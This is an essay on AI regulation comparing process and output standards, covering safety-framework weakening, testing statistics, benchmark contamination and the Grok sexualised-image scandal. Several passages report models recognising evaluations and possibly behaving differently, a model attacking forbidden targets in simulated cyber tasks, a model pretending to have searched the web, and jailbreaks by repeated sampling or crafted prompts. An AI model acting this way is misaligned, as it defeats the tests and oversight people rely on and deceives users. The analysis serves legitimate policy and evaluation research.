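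A developer can also change its own framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. They may have honest reasons, since a company that pauses alone could fall behind less careful rivals. But under laws like California's, a developer that weakens its framework and then follows the weaker version can remain fully compliant.

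A process can also decay because people count what is easy to count. A company can report how many tests it ran, how many employees it trained and how many policies it published, and all of these numbers can rise while its model gets no safer. The index's reviewers, for example, found Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable but thought that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, which an inspector who read only the policy would have missed.

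Even a good review goes out of date. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes how a system can keep its approval while its use or behaviour changes. A company might approve a tool to summarise documents, but its staff then use it to rank or screen them, which carries different legal risks. Or a person who is supposed to treat a tool's suggestions as advice might begin to approve all of them. The supplier may also release a routine update that changes how the system behaves, and nobody repeats the review because the original approval still looks valid.

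Erpenbach proposes that companies regularly check whether a system is still doing the job they approved, and treat major updates and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen the approval. This is sensible for the restaurant assistant, which caused no concern until the restaurant let it answer questions about allergens. It could become burdensome for a general-purpose model whose users find new jobs for it every day. In that case, the developer could sample what people use the model for and review the uses that have grown fastest.

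Audits are supposed to catch these problems, but a weak audit can miss all of them. Several leading companies updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, yet according to the Future of Life Institute, the frameworks sometimes lacked clear decision-makers, truly independent audits, and the numerical thresholds an auditor would need to show that a company had exceeded its limits.

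### When a weak rule lowers safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use an economic model to show that a weak rule can make a product less safe than no rule.

There are two companies in the simplest version. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular market, such as restaurants. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, and they agree how to share the revenue. The developer brings the product to a safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Their profits are:

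Developer: δ r β₁ − c₀ β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ) r β₁ − c₁ (β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company.

Suppose r is 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and both costs are 1. With no rule, the developer provides one unit of safety and the specialist adds another. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

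Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 1.6. The product was already safer than that, and the rule lowers its safety to 1.6. The developer knows the specialist must reach 1.6 regardless, so it can stop spending on safety and leave it to the specialist. Its profit rises to 3.2, while the specialist's falls to 0.64. The specialist still makes money, so it stays in the market, but it has no reason to go beyond 1.6.

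| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The other main result, shown in the last row, is that a stronger rule on both companies can benefit everyone. Because the companies share the extra revenue, each would willingly do more safety work if it could rely on the other to do the same, but normally it can't. The rule gives each company that assurance, so safety and both companies' profits rise.

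Laufer and colleagues find that the harmful effect occurs in a wide range of settings, as long as, without the rule, the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit. They also simulate a version with one developer and three specialists, where both safety and performance matter. In their example, a rule on the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three markets.

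The model makes the strong assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator can measure and enforce perfectly, and that customers pay more for a safer product. If customers can't tell which assistant is safer, the developer may already do little safety work, which would leave less for a weak rule to undermine. Some developers also worry about lawsuits or their reputation, which would give them a reason to keep working on safety.

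The rule in the model also fixes a result, so it is closer to a performance standard than to a process standard, and the model doesn't show that paperwork makes products dangerous. It does suggest that it matters who has to follow process rules. If a law made restaurants test their assistants for wrong answers about allergens but put no duties on the companies that build the underlying AI models, those companies might test less themselves. The restaurants would struggle to make up for it because they can't retrain the AI models. For this reason, it seems wise that the EU put duties on general-purpose developers as well as on the makers of high-risk systems.

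### Putting outsiders inside the company

Supporters of process rules can accept most of this evidence and reply that the remedy is better inspection. An outside auditor can compare a company's documents with its conduct. An embedded evaluator is an independent expert who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This person could also see which tests the company left out of its report, whether managers overruled the safety team, and whether a late change to the model made the earlier results irrelevant.

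The FDA pilot offers some support for this idea. In-person appraisals went into considerably more depth than remote ones, although the remote ones were also valuable. But the first appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA concluded that it would need to define in advance what an appraisal covers and use specially trained teams. An embedded evaluator without an agreed standard might produce similarly vague results.

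Independence is harder to arrange. An evaluator who depends on the company for income or access may hesitate to publish bad news. The institute behind the index now asks companies about their financial and other ties to their evaluators, which is a good start. Gray Swan has a milder form of the problem because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

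An evaluator also needs somebody to act on the findings. The index recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. Leaders who can overrule their own advisers can also ignore an outside evaluator, unless the evaluator can publish the findings or take them to a regulator.

When a company keeps a simple system secret, a law can solve the problem by forcing it to disclose how the system works. Recent AI models can sometimes tell that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model and its training records doesn't solve this problem. The argument rests on one analyst's ratings of six forms of oversight, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. It is a reason not to rely only on staged tests, but an evaluator inside the company can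 also look at what the model did when working for real users.

Regulators should expect some companies, like the factories, to report more problems at first when somebody can check their figures, even if their products haven't changed. A regulator that punished every increase would encourage companies to hide problems from the evaluator. It would do better to let the evaluator choose what to measure and keep measuring it in the same way. At the meal-planning company, for example, the evaluator could take a monthly random sample of conversations in which users mention fainting and record how many replies encouraged them to eat less.

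## Can outputs be tested well enough to serve as the standard?

An evaluator who counts how often the meal planner encourages a sick user to eat less is already measuring outputs. A regulator could skip the rest of the inspection and cap the rate of such replies, for example at one in every 100,000 conversations.

An output standard measures what the public cares about, since dangerous replies hurt people and a missing risk assessment doesn't. A company can meet the limit by any method that works, such as better training, a filter, or a nurse who takes over worrying conversations, but not by writing a longer policy. Montgomery and colleagues, who generally prefer performance standards to rules that prescribe a design, add that such standards let companies keep inventing cheaper methods and don't guarantee a market for any particular technology. From 1993 until at least 2019, every American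 administration kept an instruction for agencies to set objectives, where feasible, instead of dictating methods.

They admit that some small firms would rather have a regulator tell them exactly what to do. They also report that one of them often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." A regulator needs a standard that is easier to measure, and with AI most of the difficulty is in the measuring.

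### Public targets and private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, object that process laws leave out the most important decision, which is how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, required companies to manage their risks but didn't set that level. Governments expected technical standards bodies to supply the details, but most experts on such bodies' committees work for companies that will have to follow the standards.

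They propose that a government set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every car company would have to hire one. One regulator might write ordinary rules, while another might analyse data from every car and flag risky driving before it led to a crash. A regulator would get a licence only if it could show that its methods met the government's target, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency instead of leniency. The government would audit the results and could revoke a licence. It would then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

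Private regulators may go easy on their customers. Hadfield and Clark, who had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic respectively when they wrote the paper, raise this risk themselves, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the poorly funded official oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Their main safeguard is to have the government check results itself. That should work for car accidents, which are frequent and hard to hide, but a lax regulator could go years without a rare disaster and keep its licence.

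Hadfield and Clark also accept that competition between regulators will fail if only two or three companies make a type of AI. The scheme therefore seems better suited to the many businesses that use AI models than to the few that build the most advanced ones. It also faces Coglianese and Crum's objection that nobody can list all the results that matter for a general-purpose model.

### Three million clean trials

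Suppose a regulator does settle on one result and wants evidence that fewer than one reply in a million is dangerous. If every trial has the same chance p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The tester wants to rule out any value of p so high that a clean run would have been surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5 percent, the highest value the tester can't rule out satisfies

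(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 100. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

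Even that rate may not be low enough. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could meet the limit and still produce 100 harmful outputs. The regulator might tolerate that many wrong cooking times, but not that many replies that praise someone for starving.

Published tests are usually much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of the model's work on 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks, in which a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave no action a 4, the rating for behaviour that is part of a broader plan against the user's or company's wishes. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate on such tasks is probably below about 1 in 18,000. At the next level down, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags and its predecessor 73. A test of this size can therefore compare two models on fairly common faults, but it provides little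 information about the rarest and worst ones.

Testing also requires judging three million replies, which in practice another AI model will do. If this grader wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of harmless outputs, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms. With a true failure rate of one in a million, there would be about three real failures among them. People could check 3,000 flags in a few weeks, so the false alarms mainly add work, provided the regulator doesn't treat the raw count of flags as the failure rate. OpenAI reports that its monitor has given the top rating only by mistake or in artificial cases that staff wrote to test it.

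Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the grader catches only half of the harmful replies, three million clean trials show a rate below one in 500,000, not one in a million. To find out how much the grader misses, the tester has to check it against replies already known to be harmful or read a great many that it passed.

### Why real use breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that test requests are independent random draws from the requests that users will send. Testers often get large samples by running a small set of prompts many times. Collecting three million replies to 3,000 prompts tells them a lot about how the system handles those prompts, but very little about how it will handle a new one.

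Failures in real use also happen in clusters. If somebody finds a phrasing that gets past the meal planner's filter and posts it online, thousands of people may copy it that afternoon. The company's estimate of one in a million could then be too low, even if it was correct that morning.

A user who gets a refusal can also ask again, and the reply may differ because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model,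 the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

A criminal can write a program that asks a model the same question 10,000 times, which few people would do by hand. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A regulator therefore has to decide whether its limit applies to one attempt by an ordinary user or to everything a determined user might try, because a model could easily pass under the first interpretation and fail under the second.

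### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of trials. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity, sample replies from the copy, and then correct for the change. Suppose the copy gives a particular harmful answer once in 10 tries and the original gives it once in 10,000. Because the copy gives the answer 1,000 times as often, the tester counts each appearance as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 replies from the copy, the answer should appear about 50 times, which counts as 0.05 failures. Dividing that by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The answer would probably not have appeared at all in 500 replies from the original.

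The method matched the results of simple sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the inside of the model, so an outside regulator could use it only if the developer agreed to provide that access or was legally required to.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what will happen when a model receives far more prompts than anyone has tested. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful reply, even if it hasn't yet produced one, and look at the most dangerous prompts. They convert each probability p into a score,

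−ln(−ln p),

and find that the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly the danger can grow.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful reply to the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
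| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method partly on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the example's "1 in 60" could then be anything from 1 in 6 to 1 in 600. A company facing a fine would dispute such a forecast. The forecast seems more useful for warning the developer that a safeguard needs work before launch.

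The forecast also assumes that later prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who change their approach when it fails, although those attackers are the most likely to find the worst failures.

### When the answers leak

A test score means less if the model has already seen the answers, and published tests can end up in the text developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in a popular set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. It then questioned one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

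The grading was also poor, although three software experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct work, for instance because it did not use a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If grading can go wrong in programming, where a computer can run the answer, it will surely go wrong for advice to a distressed teenager.

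A model trained on a published list of dangerous requests might learn to refuse those and little else. The regulator could keep its test questions secret and replace them often, but companies would then know less about the standard they have to meet, and the public would find it harder to check whether the questions were fair. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the rules and some old questions, while an independent body keeps the current ones secret.

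### Products that behave well when tested

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test it turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

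The regulator had a precise limit and a physical quantity to measure. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese on how the agency spent decades refining its test procedures for these gases, until manufacturers needed teams of engineers to understand them. That detail also made the official test easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

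Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat, a language model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. This can happen because the model learns from text about AI testing and from training that rewards it for pleasing a grader. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. Often the format alone, such as an exam-style question, was enough to identify a test.

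Evaluators have started to discount their own results when a model can recognise a test, even though such a model may still behave normally. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long OpenAI's settings let it reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, partly because it had only three days for the work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model because of the same concern about test recognition.

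Counting such remarks probably understates the problem, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put this awareness into words. Evaluators also can't easily correct for the problem with a single number. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring test recognition in open models and found that they barely agreed.

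A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets, and it often considered in its reasoning that the targets might be fake. It attacked them in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 where the instructions more clearly ruled it out. The institute doesn't yet know how much the model's suspicions influenced its behavior. If the model would attack only targets it correctly believed to be fake, the test overstates the danger. However, models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

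More realistic tests will help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the worst risks arise in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI models. Being put in charge of such a task therefore gives a model good evidence that it is being tested, however convincing the details are.

### Do test scores predict anything?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators should stop relying on pre-release scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They compare AI tests with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour should also protect them at any lower speed, because engineers understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may answer the same request typed in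 capitals.

To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety test and wrote each in 20 versions with the same meaning but different wording or punctuation. They gave every version to 11 open models, which produced 35,200 replies. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percent between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20 percent. Some models refused a request for help with suicide or drug smuggling in one version and complied in another.

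This is good evidence that a single score is unreliable. But some of the variation is probably noise, since each score came from only 160 requests and only about a quarter of the comparisons between versions were statistically significant. None of the models was among the most advanced. A tester could deal with this weakness by using many versions of each question and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

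Stanovsky and colleagues are right that test scores can't guarantee safety in new conditions. But regulators rarely demand guarantees, and the American rule on child-resistant packaging allows for some children opening the bottle. Researchers can check their stronger claim, that test scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave after release.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They deleted the older model's last reply from each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replies was their forecast, which they compared with the rate after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction of the change right 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's older test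 uses prompts that had caused trouble before and covers only content that OpenAI forbids, such as sexual material. In those categories, the older test was right 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and the new forecast was right 92 percent of the time.

So Stanovsky and colleagues seem to be right about at least one important traditional test and wrong about testing in general. The new method has limits, though. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It also underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not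 appear in a simulation of one million.

Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a new ability. If the meal-planning company let its assistant order groceries, replaying last month's chats would provide almost no evidence about whether the assistant would buy laxatives for a student with an eating disorder. A regulator could reasonably accept a good result for the uses the test sampled and require a new test when the company adds a tool like this.

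Outsiders can run a weaker version of the replay. Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 to predict which of two models would behave better, and they were right about 64 percent of the time. This is better than guessing, but too inaccurate to justify a fine. To get the more accurate forecasts, a regulator would need access to companies' recent conversations, which raises serious privacy problems.

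Stanovsky and colleagues accept some use of output standards. For high-risk uses, they want a human to oversee the system and auditors to check its real outputs after release. For other uses, they would rely on warnings to users. Audits of real use avoid most of the problems with staged tests, as the road tests of Volkswagen's cars did. However, the first users then suffer from any faults the auditors find. That is tolerable for a wrong cooking time, which the company can fix within a week, but not for help with a biological weapon.

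### Harm that no single output shows

Testing is also difficult when people disagree about whether an output is harmful. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a 2021 document from the International Organization for Standardization that lists statistical measures of bias in AI. They object that these measures are controversial, and that elsewhere judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, with statistics as only part of the evidence.

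A better test wouldn't settle which outputs are fair. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans for two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 800 would repay, and in the second, which is poorer, 500 would. A system that made no mistakes would approve 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. If the law required equal approval rates of 65 percent, the system would have to refuse 150 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 150 in the second who wouldn't. Both results are easy to measure, but which one is fair depends on facts the figures leave out, such as why the second group is poorer.

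Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should make choices like this. In their scheme, one private regulator might audit a system's training data, another might run statistical tests on the system in use, and a third might ask a jury-like panel whether it treats groups fairly. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusted. This seems better than leaving the choice to engineers, though a government could also pick a target that suits its own supporters.

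The loan example is also awkward because no single decision shows the pattern. The same is true of a chatbot that answers millions of questions about the retirement age. Each answer might be accurate and polite, while the answers as a whole mention the drawbacks of raising it much more often than the benefits. A large sample would reveal the imbalance. But no independent fact determines the right balance, which makes the case close to what Rawls called pure procedural justice, and a regulator would first have to choose a balance.

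If several popular chatbots learned from similar data, they might all lean slightly the same way. The regulator could find each one within the allowed limit, even if most of the country was hearing the same slant.

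## What did the Grok image scandal show about the two standards?

In December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to undress them. Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, owned X and made Grok. The case is useful for comparing the two standards because outsiders counted the images and learned a good deal about how X had assessed its risks.

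### What happened

Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* reports that on 24 December Musk encouraged people to try Grok's new image editing feature. A user could reply to a woman's post with "@grok put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered photograph underneath. DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that the woman got a notification each time.

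On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests for Grok images rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

On 3 January, Musk first responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The next day, X warned users that it would remove unlawful material and permanently suspend offenders (Fedorczyk, *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*). Grok's account posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*), but a post by a chatbot is weak evidence of what its maker thought.

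X restricted the feature instead of switching it off. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation on X to paying users. On 14 January, it said it would stop everyone from editing real people into revealing clothing and would block generating such images where they were illegal. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

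The problem continued after the scandal left the headlines. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In September, a Canadian child-protection centre found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

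### Counting the images

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over earlier research. The estimate in CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, when Grok made about 4.6 million images on X. Researchers took a random sample of 20,000 of these images, used an AI tool to pick out photorealistic sexualised ones, and checked by hand whether the people in them were clearly under 18.

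The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives an estimate of roughly 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error could easily have made it a fifth too high or too low.

CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. It covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual poses and worse. CCDH didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it can't tell how many of the pictures altered a real person's photograph, or how many of those people had consented. Some later writers describe the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH does not, and its method can't determine how many meet the legal definition.

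Other counts support the general picture. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January and conservatively estimated that 41 percent were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 percent of images showed people in minimal clothing and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That 2 percent is four times CCDH's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that weren't sexualised.

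### X's risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. X could therefore breach the Act before Grok had generated any images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual reports X had produced under this duty and found that none of them assessed Grok. Vergnolle also examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system. In either case, X should have included Grok in its reports.

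The reports did cover child sexual abuse material, but they dealt with protecting minors mostly through age checks and controls on who could use the platform. In one report, X called this material a "highly adversarial area", concluded that its controls were managing the problem, and classed the spread of the material as a "low risk item". This is a fairly clear example of paper compliance, because X produced the report but left out the product that was about to cause the scandal.

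Vergnolle adds that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The size of the team probably doesn't explain the failure, because one employee could have discovered the problem in a minute by typing the request. There had also been warnings. Grok's video generator had produced sexual deepfakes of celebrities when it launched, and Fedorczyk says that victims of the image tool had raised concerns before the scandal.

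The harm was clearly foreseeable, then, and the company may well have foreseen it. Virginia's attorney general alleges that it deliberately chose weak safeguards to attract users. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes the state's complaint on Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its behaviour. The prompt allegedly told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. No court has ruled on these allegations.

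If they are true, a duty to look for risks would have helped less than its supporters hope. Such a duty works best on a company that would rather avoid harm but hasn't looked hard enough. If a company already knows about the danger and expects to profit from the feature, a regulator has to order it to act. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce their risks as well as list them, but the European Commission opened its case on 26 January, nearly two weeks after X announced its main restrictions.

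The Commission has since shown that it can challenge the substance of a company's risk assessment. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes how the Commission called Meta's assessment of under-age users "incomplete and arbitrary" and faulted the shopping site Temu for relying on general information about e-commerce instead of studying its own service. X's 2026 report seems open to the same criticism. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that X now admits that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses images that people make elsewhere.

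In the earlier table of careful and careless firms, X belongs with the careless firm whose system did harm, which fails both standards. The scandal therefore can't show which standard is fairer. It is more useful for showing when each standard could have stopped the harm and what that would have required.

### Which images were unlawful?

An output standard needs a list of unacceptable outputs, but existing laws covered only some of the images Grok made. DiResta and Szóka set out the American law, and Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, summarises the British law.

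| Type of image | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image made from a photograph of a real child | Unlawful. Several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect it | Unlawful to possess |
| Sexual image of an invented child | Protected speech unless it is obscene | Unlawful to possess |
| Intimate image of a real adult, without consent | A federal crime to publish knowingly | A crime to share and, since 6 February 2026, to create or request |

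Many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis, and their legal status is less certain. DiResta and Szóka think the images of a 14-year-old actress in a bikini and "donut glaze" probably don't count as child sexual abuse material under American law. Ofcom said only that the images on X "may amount to criminal offences". So a rule that applied only to illegal outputs could have let X publish much of what caused the outrage.

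Consent is another difficulty, because moderators can't determine it from the picture alone. They can usually recognise child sexual abuse material by looking at it or by checking it against a database of known images. But whether a picture of an adult in her underwear is lawful may depend on whether she agreed to it. Platforms therefore rely on women to report pictures of themselves.

### What removal and punishment could do

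The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images on request. Platforms must also look for identical copies, but the Act doesn't require Grok to refuse when another user uploads the same photograph and asks for a slightly different picture.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise the EU's rules for taking effect only after the harm is done and relying on victims to find the images. They note that American and British rules now at least set a deadline of 48 hours. At the average rate that CCDH estimated, 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced about 550,000 more in the time allowed for removing one. Removal could not have kept up with Grok, though it still helps the woman concerned because fewer people will see the picture.

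Punishing users has a similar problem of scale. X suspended some accounts, and its parent company has sued at least three users. The threat of prison may deter people who want to make images of child abuse, but it is less likely to deter someone who sees thousands of others entering the same six-word prompt. It also has no effect on requests that are cruel but legal.

Preventing Grok from making the images would have been more effective, and in this case it would have been easy to test. Output testing is hardest when failures happen once in a million replies, but here a regulator could have typed twenty obvious requests before the launch and checked the results. The exception is child sexual abuse material. American law on possessing it is so strict that a company testing whether its model will produce it may be breaking the law. DiResta and Szóka support a proposal to protect people who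 run such tests in good faith.

### Content and capability

Just Security argues that older platform rules assume the platform supplies capabilities such as hosting and search, while users supply the content. Regulators could therefore restrict content by requiring platforms to remove posts and ban users. But when Grok makes an image, the platform's own capability is the immediate cause of the image's existence.

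Just Security argues that regulators should control what the model can generate, everywhere, because removing posts doesn't stop people from making new images, and moderators' work grows with the number of images. Blocking requests in certain countries doesn't solve the problem either, because the harm depends on who is in the picture and who sees it. A user abroad can make a fake image of a British woman that her colleagues in London see within minutes. Regulators wouldn't need a new theory of harm to impose such controls, since nearly everyone already accepts that these images are wrong.

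The argument is persuasive about Grok, but it is wrong to say that the distinction between content and capability collapsed. The scandal instead collapsed the assumption that the platform has the capability and somebody else makes the content. We can still distinguish what a model can make from what it has made, and a rule on capabilities would be meaningless if we couldn't.

British law shows the problem with keeping that assumption, because the same Grok picture could fall under the Online Safety Act if it was made on X but not if it was made in the standalone Grok service. Ofcom explained in February that the Act covers an AI image if users can share it with each other on the service, if it comes from a search, or if it is pornographic. That includes Grok's pictures on X, but Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone service. According to Indicator's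 *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had reported that people used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

A rule on capabilities, like a limit on outputs, must also specify how hard a determined user can try before the rule stops applying. Just Security focuses on images that anyone can get with "trivial prompts". That is a sensible place to start, because a rule covering everything an expert could extract would ban image models.

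Controlling Grok would not end this kind of abuse either. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight women still online, and pages that linked another 22 members' names or portraits to "nudifier" tools. Most of this material is on small sites, often offshore. But a rule for large companies would still have prevented much of the public harassment on X, where the pictures appeared in front of the victim and her followers.

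### Are the users responsible?

X's main defence is that the people who typed the requests are to blame. In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleged that he had designed prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and had broken the terms of service. Stanciuc (2026) believes, in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, that this was the first time an AI company had sued a user over what its own system had produced. At the same time, xAI was defending a claim in London's High Court that the developer should be held responsible for such images.

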